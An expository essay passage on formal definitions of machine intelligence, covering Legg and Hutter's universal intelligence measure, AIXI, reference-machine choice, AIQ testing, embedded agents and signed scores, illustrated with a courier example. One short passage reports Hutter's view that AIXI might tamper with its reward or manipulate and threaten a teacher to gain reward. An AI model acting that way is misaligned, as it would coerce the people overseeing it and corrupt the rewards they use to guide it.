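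V depends only on the rewards, not on the courier's route, so a policy that does the same thing everywhere gets full credit wherever that works. As in Braithwaite's count, the fixed-route courier gets credit for the closures of B and C. Varying the means raises the score indirectly. The full sum includes environments in which road A leads nowhere, and for any other fixed series of actions it includes environments in which that series fails, so an agent that can't change its route will lose reward in many of them.

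The formula also has no baseline. The wandering courier scores 0.055 by luck alone, and an environment that always gives the maximum reward adds the same amount to every agent's score. As with expected optimization power, a score above zero does not show skill, and only comparisons between agents are informative.

### From a random agent to AIXI

*Universal Intelligence* tests the formula by ranking a series of agents. A random agent scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue also scores low because it plays only chess, which is a complex environment. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to the total.

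A very simple learner does better than either. It keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This is enough to exploit some pattern in almost every environment.

The simple learner can still fail in easy environments. Legg and Hutter describe one with two actions, up and down, that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The agent should alternate, but the simple learner's table does not record its last action. A learner that remembers the last two cycles can find the pattern.

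Both learners fail in an environment modeled on a playground slide, because they consider only the next reward. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, while climbing gives none but lets the agent slide down in the next cycle for a larger one. All rewards halve with each cycle, and resting earns a sixteenth of what sliding would earn in the same cycle. An agent that always climbs collects about 5.3 times as much reward as one that always rests, so a learner that adds up the next two rewards before choosing will do better.

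This ordering is sensible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it without proving it. They reason that each learner can adapt to everything its predecessor could and more. However, a table covering two cycles has many more entries to fill, so where only the latest observation matters, the learner with the longer memory will take longer to find the best action and may collect less reward. Legg and Hutter say only that the ordering holds "in general", and they concede that more complex agents are hard to compare. They could not place humans on the scale either. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so some learning algorithms might outscore a person.

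At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined before the measure existed. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in cycle *k* in one line, which in condensed form is

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program *q*, of length ℓ(*q*), that would produce the whole series of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. Each "max" is a choice of action, and the Σ after it averages over what the environment might send back. AIXI thus looks ahead to the final cycle, *m*, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It learns because each new observation rules out the programs that would have produced a different one.

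In the couriers' town, AIXI would start by assigning a probability of 4/7 to all roads being open and 1/7 to each closure. It might set out on road A. If it met a barrier there, it would rule out every layout except the one with A closed, turn back and take another road. Its score is 0.875, so the flexible courier already does as well as AIXI in a town this small.

AIXI has the highest Υ by definition, so its top score is no evidence that Υ measures intelligence. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines AIXI as the policy with the highest value in the mixture of all environments, and Υ is a policy's value in that mixture. Legg and Hutter also derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, proving that this ordering reliably tracks intelligence would also prove AIXI universally optimal. No computer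 can calculate AIXI's actions or an agent's Υ exactly.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI has the best average performance but is not the best agent in every environment. A game from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* shows why. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering "Yes" and nothing for "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering "Yes" every time, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, so they average over environments instead of looking at any one of them.

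### The goal as a reward

An agent must know what its goal is to pursue it. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words wouldn't work even with a dog. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards to convey the goal, as animal trainers do. Hutter treats reaching a goal as the special case in which the agent receives its only reward at the end, for achieving the goal.

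This makes the target set part of the environment. A town with the reward at the depot and the same town with the reward at the station are two different environments, so summing over environments also sums over goals. Specifying the environment therefore specifies the test completely.

The simplification changes what the couriers' scores mean. Suppose a town pays 1/2 for a correct delivery on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, which adds up to 1, and that towns that pay at the depot and towns that pay at the station have equal weight. The flexible courier earns 1 in a depot town and 0 in a station town, an average of 0.5. The misdirected courier earns 0 in a depot town and 1 in a station town, which also averages 0.5. A courier who tries the depot first, and switches to the station if no reward comes, earns 1 in a depot town and 0.5 in a station town, an average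 of 0.75. The flexible courier therefore scores no better than the misdirected one, and the courier who can find out which address pays scores highest.

In discussing tests on animals, Legg and Hutter admit that measuring performance by rewards does not separate learning what the task is from solving it. A courier who averages 0.75 may have lost reward while stuck on the roads or while looking for the right address. In James's example, Romeo already knows that he wants Juliet, so he only has to work out how to reach her.

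In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter accept that reward is really an interpretation of the environment's state, not something the universe supplies. In people, that interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. They say that the most accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent. For convenience, they make the goal system part of the environment. They could not have put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

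Keeping the reward outside the agent only partly solves this, because an agent may be able to influence whoever gives the reward. Hutter thinks AIXI probably would not tamper with its own reward system if this led to an early death and so to little reward in the long run. But he also says it might manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward. In an environment where threats work, such an agent would get a high value, because value depends only on reward.

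Using rewards also limits which goals the formula can represent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when maximising a sum of rewards can represent a goal. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and gambles on those histories. Four standard conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, as it can in Legg and Hutter's environments. The preferences must compare any two options, and they must not run in a circle. A preference for one option over another must stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. If one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two must be equally good. The paper adds a fifth condition for rewards that depend only on the agent's latest observation and action.

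The requirement to compare any two options is the most restrictive in practice. Suppose a dispatcher wants parcels to arrive early and couriers to stay unhurt, but refuses to say how many minutes of delay would be as bad as a broken leg. The dispatcher then leaves some outcomes unranked, which is different from ranking them equally. No reward can express this, because any choice of numbers would fix how many minutes equal an injury. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that rewards can't represent goals whose values can't be measured on a common scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) finds the same assumption in Legg and Hutter's sum over environments, which measures success in every environment on one scale.

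### Replies to objections

Legg and Hutter describe the two most common reactions to their work. Some people said that an equation for intelligence was obviously wrong, but none could explain why, even when pressed. Others said that it was obviously right and that everyone already knew it. Legg and Hutter agree that the formula follows fairly easily if one accepts the cycle of actions and rewards, but they say that nobody had put the parts together before.

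Some philosophical objections concern what happens inside the agent. Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. John Searle argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter answer that a table with a high Υ would be amazingly good at solving problems, and that they don't care how it does so. If understanding improves performance in some environment, that improvement is already included in Υ, and if it has no measurable effect, it doesn't matter for their purposes. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will.

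That is consistent, and it takes the outside observer's position further than James did. But it won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a result achieved with enormous resources shows less intelligence. Υ does count one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns from fewer observations usually collects more reward. However, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so the planning courier would lose no reward by studying a map for an hour.

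Another objection is that the real universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is incomputable in their sense. Quantum computers can be faster than ordinary ones, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time. Even if some process turned out to be incomputable, computable theories have described the world very accurately so far, so an agent that copes with computable environments would probably cope with ours. This is a strong reply, because the definition needs only a good approximation of the real universe.

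Critics have also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no search method performs better than any other on average when all possible problems count equally. The theorem does not apply here because the problems don't count equally. Legg and Hutter allow that a similar result might limit how well any computable agent could score. They add that if people scored above such a limit, it would prove that something in human thinking is not computable.

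The reply to the theorem depends on the weights, and therefore on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the razor as a reason for weighting them this way. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge a related criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems meant to be useful in our world. They consider counting only tasks that interest people, now or in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. They say that their own use of the score "is not literal". They use it as a continuous scale from human-level AI to AIXI, without needing to mark exact thresholds.

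## Choosing the weights and computing a score

Suppose the town has two fixed-route couriers, one who knows only road A and one who knows only road B. If the layout with A closed has a weight of 1/2 and the other three layouts have 1/8 each, the road-A courier succeeds in those three and scores 0.375. The road-B courier fails only when B is closed and scores 0.75. If the layout with B closed gets the 1/2 instead, the two scores swap, even though each courier still knows the same road.

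The flexible courier succeeds in every layout, so it scores 0.875 both times, the maximum these weights allow. Changing the weights can change which of two agents ranks higher only if each does better than the other in at least one layout.

### The reference machine

In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program on a reference machine. Choosing that machine is like choosing a programming language, since an environment that takes one line to describe in one language may take a page in another. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) give the usual argument that this choice changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant, because any machine that can run every program can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length.

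A constant difference in description length can change the weights a lot, because each extra bit halves a weight. The two sets of weights above correspond to two machines. On the first, the layout with A closed takes 1 bit and the others take 3, while on the second, the layout with B closed is the one that takes 1 bit. The lengths differ by at most 2 bits between the machines, but that is enough to reverse the ranking. Even a 20-bit translator, which would be remarkably short, allows weights to differ by a factor of about a million.

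The constant does little harm in prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors when a program predicts a computable sequence. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so it can recover from bad initial weights. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so if its weights lead it to avoid road B, it may never find out that road B was open.

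### What an unlucky machine can do

Leike and Hutter start by noting that one can shrink all of these weights by the same factor and give the freed weight to any single environment. Every environment still has a weight above zero, so the new weights are as "universal" as the old ones.

This is enough to bring AIXI's score close to zero. AIXI has to take some first action. Suppose that in one environment that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

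A subtler construction, the dogmatic prior, changes the weights that AIXI itself uses. It starts with any policy that a computer can carry out, such as the fixed-route courier's. It then adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows that policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. This environment gets 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

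As long as AIXI obeys the policy, it observes the same things whether or not disobedience would be ruinous, so no evidence can change its 99 per cent belief that it would be. The expected value of disobeying is therefore less than 0.01, and AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than that from the policy. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get about half.

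An AIXI with such weights can score arbitrarily close to the bottom of the ordinary scale. If the test itself uses the dogmatic weights, the chosen policy scores arbitrarily close to the top, even if that policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also build a machine on which all agents with a limited lifetime get the same score. Each of its programs begins with extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all the scrambles, every series of actions earns the same reward.

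Without weights, one agent ranks above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, as the flexible courier does in its four layouts. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when all computable environments count, because wherever two policies choose differently, some environment rewards one choice forever and never rewards the other. Even the fixed-route courier has no agent ranked above it in this sense, since some computable environment rewards only agents that stop at the barrier on road A.

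In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) argues from practice that any selection of test problems biases the result, so comparisons yield at most a partial order. If the environments are not weighted, no agent ranks above another across all computable environments.

### Looking for a natural machine

Defenders of the measure can answer that nobody would choose these machines. The one that makes all agents tie has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime, and it would need rebuilding for an agent that lived longer. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to define one. He imagined machines simulating one another, with a simulation more probable if it needed only a short translator. He looked for a stable long-run share for each machine,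 but no stable distribution exists.

Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from an agreed machine. This excludes the machine that makes long-lived agents tie, because ordinary programs need one extra bit on it for every step of the agent's life. But it does little to exclude dogmatic machines, which can also have short translators. In the 99 per cent example, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but "do nothing" has a very short description. The choice of agreed machine would also need to be justified.

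*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) repeats an earlier suggestion that agents should train on sample environments before the test. AIXI would then score well on any machine. Training addresses the complaint that a good agent may meet weights it did not expect, but it doesn't establish which weights are right, because well-trained agents would still learn to do nothing on the machine that favours doing nothing.

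The more promising defence is to pick a simple machine, run the test and see whether the scores make sense.

### Sampling random programs

Nobody can calculate the scores exactly. The formula covers infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever, and Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To be sure a program is the shortest, we would have to know what all the shorter ones do. Some of those run for a very long time without finishing, and there is no general method for determining which will ever stop.

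Legg and Veness avoid calculating complexity at all. They generate random bits until these form a complete program, and use that program as an environment. A program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the weights are already in the sample and a plain average is enough:

score = (1/N) Σ (reward the agent earned in program *i*)

where the sum runs over the N programs drawn. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. An environment that many programs produce counts for somewhat more than its shortest program alone would give it.

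Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a language with eight symbols for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. In each cycle the program reads the agent's actions, then writes a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded the roughly 10 per cent of programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

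They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs:

- **Random** chooses every action by chance.
- **Freq** tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
- **Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ)** are forms of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- **MC-AIXI** is a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans with it.

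With 100,000 cycles per program, the scores rose in the order of that list. In shorter trials all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its model takes a long time to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score.

Legg and Veness had expected this order, and BF was the first machine they tried. The results looked much the same when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the reward and the observation on the tape. This is some evidence that a simple machine picked without much thought gives sensible scores. But every variant was a version of BF, and they count the whole experiment as one data point. They expect that a machine resembling the list-based language Lisp would favour agents good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents good with logical rules.

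Vadinský (2018) repeated the test in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. The results for Freq and the Q-learners matched the originals, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of available actions had some effect, contrary to the first report. Vadinský found the test reliable overall, though dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings.

In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) added two methods that train neural networks. With enough training, both reached about the same best score as Q-learning, but after short training the gaps in score were large. Choosing the length of the trials therefore also sets how much weight the test gives to quick learning.

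### Difficulty that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that the weights fall too heavily on trivial environments. They estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits have about 95 per cent of the weight. An agent that did well in complex environments but was careless in simple ones would score badly, and the score would depend heavily on which environments were simplest on the chosen reference machine.

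Their "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment, uses only environments that are reward-sensitive and balanced. In a reward-sensitive environment, the agent can always do something that changes its later reward, even after a mistake it can't undo. In a balanced environment, rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random averages zero.

The couriers' town becomes balanced if the depot gives a reward of 1 and every other place gives a reward of −1/15. The wandering courier then averages 0 and the fixed-route courier averages 0.73, so luck no longer produces a positive score on average, as it did in Legg and Hutter's sum.

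To make complexity computable, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program, and consider only a limited number of cycles. The test then runs as follows:

1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Pick an unused environment of about that complexity, let the agent act until time runs out, and record its average reward.
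3. Multiply the complexity by 1 + reward/2, and the time limit by 1.5.
4. Repeat, and average all the recorded rewards.

For example, at a complexity of 4, a reward of 0.5 raises the complexity to 5 and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 3. The time limit grows quickly enough to suit slow agents. The first 35 environments take less than three seconds in total, and the 36th is the first to last longer than a second. A person would get zero on most of those early environments, which lowers their score in a short test but hardly matters in a long one. In a second version of the test, the limit is a number of cycles, so speed doesn't affect the score.

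A fast agent could exploit a time limit by acting at random until its average reward happened to be positive and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore propose that if an agent uses only a fraction of the time, only that fraction of its rewards should count, starting from the first. If it takes ten actions in the first fifth of the time and then rests, only the first two count, which excludes the lucky streak that led it to stop.

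A harder problem is that the score is the agent's average reward, not the difficulty level it reaches. If an agent settles at a level where its successes and failures keep the difficulty steady, its average indicates little about how high that level is. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected able agents to keep reaching higher levels, because large environments contain simple patterns they can exploit, but had not confirmed that this would keep the averages above zero.

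In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified test to both people and programs. Legg and Veness report that the test used small environments of three, six or nine states with random connections, and that people did no better than a basic form of Q-learning. They suspect that the patterns were too random to suit people. If so, the result reflects the choice of environments more than human intelligence, because the environments lacked most of the regularities that people are good at using.

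### A language model as the reference machine

One remedy is a machine whose short programs describe things that matter in our world. Legg and Veness considered building three-dimensional space and elementary physics into the machine, but thought this would be much harder than using BF. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model, which already reflects much human culture.

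The exam updates the C-test of 1998, in which people continue letter series such as a, d, g, j, and the shortest program for a series sets its difficulty. In the new version, the program is a phrase in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to those words after the start of the series. The difficulty is this length plus the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model needs to carry out the phrase. "The kings and queens of England" takes few bits on this machine, whereas a BF program would have to spell out every name.

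A series qualifies only if all explanations of similar complexity continue it the same way. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because "the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "one a, then each letter twice" gives d.

Hernández-Orallo gave the exam to twelve language models, using a much smaller model as the reference machine. Performance fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks. The small machine could certify problems over a range of about 190 bits beyond the reach of the strongest model tested.

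This is good evidence that the difficulty scale works for language models, which learned from much the same culture as the reference machine. The scale would mean little for an animal, or for a person who had never heard of England, so the exam gives up some of the universality that Legg and Hutter wanted. The exam also tests only how well a system continues a series. Legg and Veness had already criticized the original C-test for leaving out exploration, and a test of predicting the next letter can't show whether a courier would go round a barrier.

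### Separate weights for goals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel built the dependence on weights into the definition. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he proposed "pragmatic general intelligence", which is an agent's expected performance when goals come from one distribution and environments from another. In simplified form it is

Σ ν(μ) γ(g) V(π, μ, g)

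where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g) is the weight of goal g, and V is how well the agent π achieves that goal there, over a period that suits the goal. Goertzel wanted a definition closer to people and practical AI systems, which have some general ability but are partly specialised for the goals and surroundings they usually meet.

In Legg and Hutter's version, the reference machine determines the relative weights of towns that pay at the depot and towns that pay at the station. In Goertzel's version, the dispatcher can keep the four road layouts equally likely and separately decide that 90 per cent of parcels go to the depot. The flexible courier, which always goes to the depot, then scores 0.9, and the misdirected courier scores 0.1.

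This removes the need for a reference machine and makes the weights visible to everyone. It also makes them easier to rig, since the misdirected courier gets the highest score if the dispatcher gives most of the weight to the station. The definition is therefore most useful when the weights can come from records of real goals and environments, though two people with different records may rank the same agents differently.

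Goertzel also defined an "efficient" version, which *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates as performance divided by the computational effort spent on each goal. Counting only computation avoids adding up unlike resources, but it ignores money, so a courier who pays the road crew to lift the barrier would still get full credit.

An average also can't distinguish a narrow agent from a broad one. If half the parcels go to each address, the flexible courier scores 0.5 by always succeeding at the depot and never at the station. A courier who succeeds half the time at both also scores 0.5. Goertzel's 2010 paper therefore includes a separate "degree of generality", meant to tell general AI apart from narrow AI. Any such measure depends on how someone divides the goals. If the depot's front and back doors count as two goals instead of one, a courier who serves only the depot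 looks broader.

### Agents that the environment runs

All these versions keep the agent outside its environment. Nothing in the town can damage a courier's memory, and the courier can think for any length of time unless the examiner adds a limit. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI, the best agent by Legg and Hutter's measure, would compute forever and never act.

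They put the agent inside the environment in two steps. They first move its code and memory there, so that the agent can only propose the next version of itself and the environment determines which version actually comes next. They then have the environment run the code as well. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because both are changes to the same memory. The value of a history *h* is

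V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) [w · u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

where the sum runs over the agent's possible next states π, and hπ is the history with that state added. ρ gives each state's probability, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and w is how much that moment counts. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value, among those no longer than the number of bits its programmers are willing to write.

The definition now accounts for the downsides of thinking without setting how much one resource is worth relative to another. While the planning courier studies the map for an hour, roads can close and the parcel can spoil. The environment also limits how much the agent can compute, so the definition needs no separate time limit.

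Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside the square, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart, so a good starting program has to find ways to avoid them. The program need not contain a description of this goal.

The new definition requires a choice of ρ and u. If ρ is a mixture of all computable environments, the definition again depends on the choice of reference machine. If ρ is meant to describe our own universe, we need a good model of it, and Orseau and Ring admit that they greatly lack insight into what that would be. The choice of utility u is just as open. With the heart as the goal, the score measures how well the agent survives, but another utility could rank the same programs differently.

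An embedded agent's score also depends on more than its behaviour. In Legg and Hutter's framework an environment responds only to what an agent does, but an environment that contains the agent's code can respond to the code too. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and all other agents the full reward. Two couriers who took the same roads to the same depot could therefore score 0 and 1 if their code differed.

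It may even be unclear which part of the world is the agent. The heart can drift away from the original square, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings can disappear after the first few steps. Orseau and Ring leave open whether the starting program, the utility function or something else determines the agent's identity. The score still belongs to the starting program, so a program that builds a better successor and then disappears can get credit for what the successor achieves.

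## Weighing accurate arrival against confident pursuit of a wrong goal

On most of the scales so far, the wandering and misdirected couriers score close together at the bottom, although the wandering courier scatters its parcels over the town and the misdirected one takes them all to the station. A score could count these failures as equal, give the misdirected courier less for being reliably wrong, or give it more for getting through every closure.

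### Worse than chance

David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers following a bad rule worse than acting at random. In his example, someone who twists a Rubik's cube at random would eventually solve it, but with about 43 quintillion arrangements this would take many lifetimes. In Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2015), an interview, Krakauer calls this ignorance, because the player doesn't know what to do and performs no better than chance. Someone who turns the same face over and over will never solve the cube, and he calls that stupidity. He describes intelligence as a set of rules that guarantees a solution within a certain number of steps. In *Complexity & Stupidity*, he told Harris (2016) that a stupid rule takes longer than chance or never works, and that people still pursue it "with alacrity and enthusiasm".

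A player who turns only one face can sometimes solve the cube. Four quarter turns bring the face back to where it began, so this player sees just four arrangements. If the solved cube is one of them, the player reaches it within three turns, much faster than random twisting would on average. Similarly, the fixed-route courier does as well as anyone when road A is open but gets stuck for good when it is closed. A rule can therefore do worse than chance from some starting points and better from others.

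Krakauer's three cases match the sign of K, the search efficiency that Chis-Ciure and Levin defined. K is 0 for ignorance, positive for intelligence and negative for stupidity. A player who never solves the cube has a K of minus infinity, as does the misdirected courier.

The disadvantage of failing every time grows with the number of attempts. On a single day, the wandering courier has a 6 per cent chance of reaching the depot and the misdirected courier has none, a small difference. If both keep trying with the same parcel, the wandering courier has a 48 per cent chance of delivering it within 10 days and a 96 per cent chance within 50, while the misdirected courier's chance remains zero.

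Krakauer also identifies stupidity by what happens when more data comes in. More data helps an ignorant person, who lacks it, and also someone who is merely wrong. With a stupid rule, more data does not improve the chance of a right answer and may lower it. He gives the example of the astronomer Percival Lowell, who thought that lines on Mars were an irrigation system built by aliens. In Krakauer's telling, the more Lowell looked, the more canals he saw, and he took this as support for his idea.

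The two tests can give different results. Suppose a courier goes to the station on Monday, hears that the parcel has come back, and goes to the depot on Tuesday. On Monday the courier had no chance of success, which is worse than random, but was only wrong, since one piece of news was enough to correct the mistake. A courier who keeps going to the station no matter how many parcels come back fails both tests. To distinguish the two couriers, a record of where they ended up must also show what news they received.

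### Scores below zero

Legg and Hutter's measure uses rewards from 0 to 1, so no agent can score below zero. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow rewards from −1 to 1, so that an environment can punish an agent as well as reward it. They keep the same weighted sum over environments, but admit only environments in which every agent's expected total reward lies between −1 and 1. This excludes, for example, an environment whose rewards alternate between +1 and −1 forever, because the total never converges. They argue that if intelligence is the ability to collect reward, an agent that mostly collects punishment should have a negative score.

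If a courier scores +1 for reaching the depot, −1 for reaching the station and 0 for reaching any other place, the flexible courier scores 1. The fixed-route courier scores 0.75, provided that the one wrong place it reaches is not the station. The wandering courier averages 0, because its 1/16 chance of +1 cancels its 1/16 chance of −1, and the misdirected courier scores −1. Krakauer's cube example suggests the same order, with chance at zero and reliable failure below it.

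The size of the gap, however, depends on the reward at the station. In the balanced town described earlier, where every place except the depot has a reward of −1/15, the wandering courier still averages 0 but the misdirected courier scores only −0.07. If every wrong place has a reward of −1, the wandering courier scores −0.875, almost as low as the misdirected one. A heavy penalty for the station alone makes more sense if a parcel is worse off there than at other wrong places, for example because thieves work there.

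Interpreting a negative score also requires a meaningful zero point. Alexander and Hutter point out that an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment would behave no differently if every reward fell by 1, unless it could stop playing. A gambler should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should leave at once if it always pays between −1 and 0. Zero is the value of quitting when an agent can quit, and has to be defined some other way when it can't.

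Alexander and Hutter fix it with a symmetry. They pair each agent with a dual, which reacts to every reward as the original would react to a punishment of the same size, and the other way round. The dual applies the same ingenuity to collecting punishment. Each environment also has a dual, which is the same world with the sign of every reward reversed. If we replace both the agent and the environment by their duals, the expected total changes sign:

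V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

where the bar marks a dual.

They find it natural for an agent and its dual to have opposite overall scores. Their informal argument uses an agent that tosses a coin at the start, then behaves like the original on heads and like the dual on tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its own dual but makes no real difference, so both versions should score the same. If an agent and its dual can have the same score only when it is 0, the coin-tossing agent scores 0. Its score is also the average of the original's and the dual's, so those two must be equal and opposite.

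The weights can break this symmetry. If a town that rewards arrival at the depot has a shorter program than the same town with its rewards negated, a courier who heads for the depot regardless gets a positive score only because of the choice of reference machine. Alexander and Hutter therefore require a machine on which each environment has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its dual. They prove that such machines exist by adding a keyword, POS or NEG, to the start of every program. NEG reverses the sign of the rewards, so the shortest programs for an environment and its dual have equal length. An agent's score is then the negative of its dual's score.

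This partly answers a question that Leike and Hutter left open about what makes a reference machine a reasonable choice. But the condition leaves most of the weights free. A machine that gives more weight to towns with road A closed can meet it as easily as one that gives more weight to towns with road B closed.

An agent that ignores rewards therefore scores exactly 0. Reversing the rewards doesn't change its behavior, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal its own negative. For example, an agent that repeats one action forever may happen to earn reward in some environment, but it loses the same amount in the dual environment, which has the same weight.

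All four couriers ignore rewards. The flexible courier reacts to barriers, but it would keep going to the depot even if the reward there were −1. All four therefore have a universal intelligence of 0 on a symmetric machine. The misdirected courier scored −1 in one town, but in the town with reversed rewards it scores 1 and the flexible courier scores −1.

A courier has to respond to rewards to score above or below zero. If the payments, positive or negative, again start at 1/2 and halve each day, the earlier courier who tries the depot first and switches to the station if the depot doesn't pay earns 1 in the original town and −1/2 + 1/2 = 0 in the reversed one, for an average of 0.5. Its dual also starts at the depot, but stays only if the payment there is negative. The dual earns 0 in the original town and −1 in the reversed one, for an average of −0.5.

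This separates two things that Krakauer counts as stupidity. A courier who learns nothing from the payments scores 0, and the score falls below 0 only if the courier uses the payments to do worse.

### Answering every question wrong

Alexander and Hutter also consider taking the absolute value of the score. They compare a negative score to getting every answer wrong on a true-or-false test. This is as hard as getting every answer right, so we might suppose the person did it on purpose. Someone guessing on a 20-question test would manage it about once in a million attempts. Alexander and Hutter quote Socrates, who says in one of Plato's dialogues that an ignorant person who wants to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, whereas a wise person can lie every time.

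They do not choose between the two versions. In their view, the signed score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards to one extreme, high or low. The misdirected courier ties with the flexible one by absolute value in the town where the rewards are +1 and −1.

The comparison with the test works because each question has only two answers, so anyone who can always pick the wrong one must know the right one. If each question had 16 answers, a guesser would get all 20 wrong about 28 per cent of the time. Always missing the depot therefore takes little skill. The courier's skill lies in always reaching the station, and the absolute value credits this only because the reward there happens to be −1. If the reward were 0, as at the other wrong places, the misdirected courier would score 0 with or without the absolute value.

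Someone who knew that an agent had a negative score could make the agent useful by reversing its rewards. (This would not help with the misdirected courier, which ignores rewards and needs a new address.) But it can be impossible to find out whether a score is negative. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that gives the agent a reward of 0.01 and then lets it submit a computer program. An agent that submits one loses 0.51, and later receives 1 if the program ever finishes running. Its total is therefore 0.5 if the program finishes and −0.5 if it runs forever.

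They then choose a symmetric machine that gives nearly all the weight to this environment and its dual. For an agent that accepts the offer in the first environment and declines it in the dual, the sign of the score depends on whether the program ever finishes, which no general method can determine. They leave open whether every symmetric machine has this problem.

### Distance from a goal distribution

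With rewards, the dispatcher has to assign a reward to every place. The dispatcher could instead write down how often parcels should end up at each place, and measure how far a courier's results are from those frequencies. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) defines agents' objectives in this way. The agent should minimize the KL divergence between the actual distribution of everything it senses, represents internally and does, and a target distribution that expresses what it prefers.

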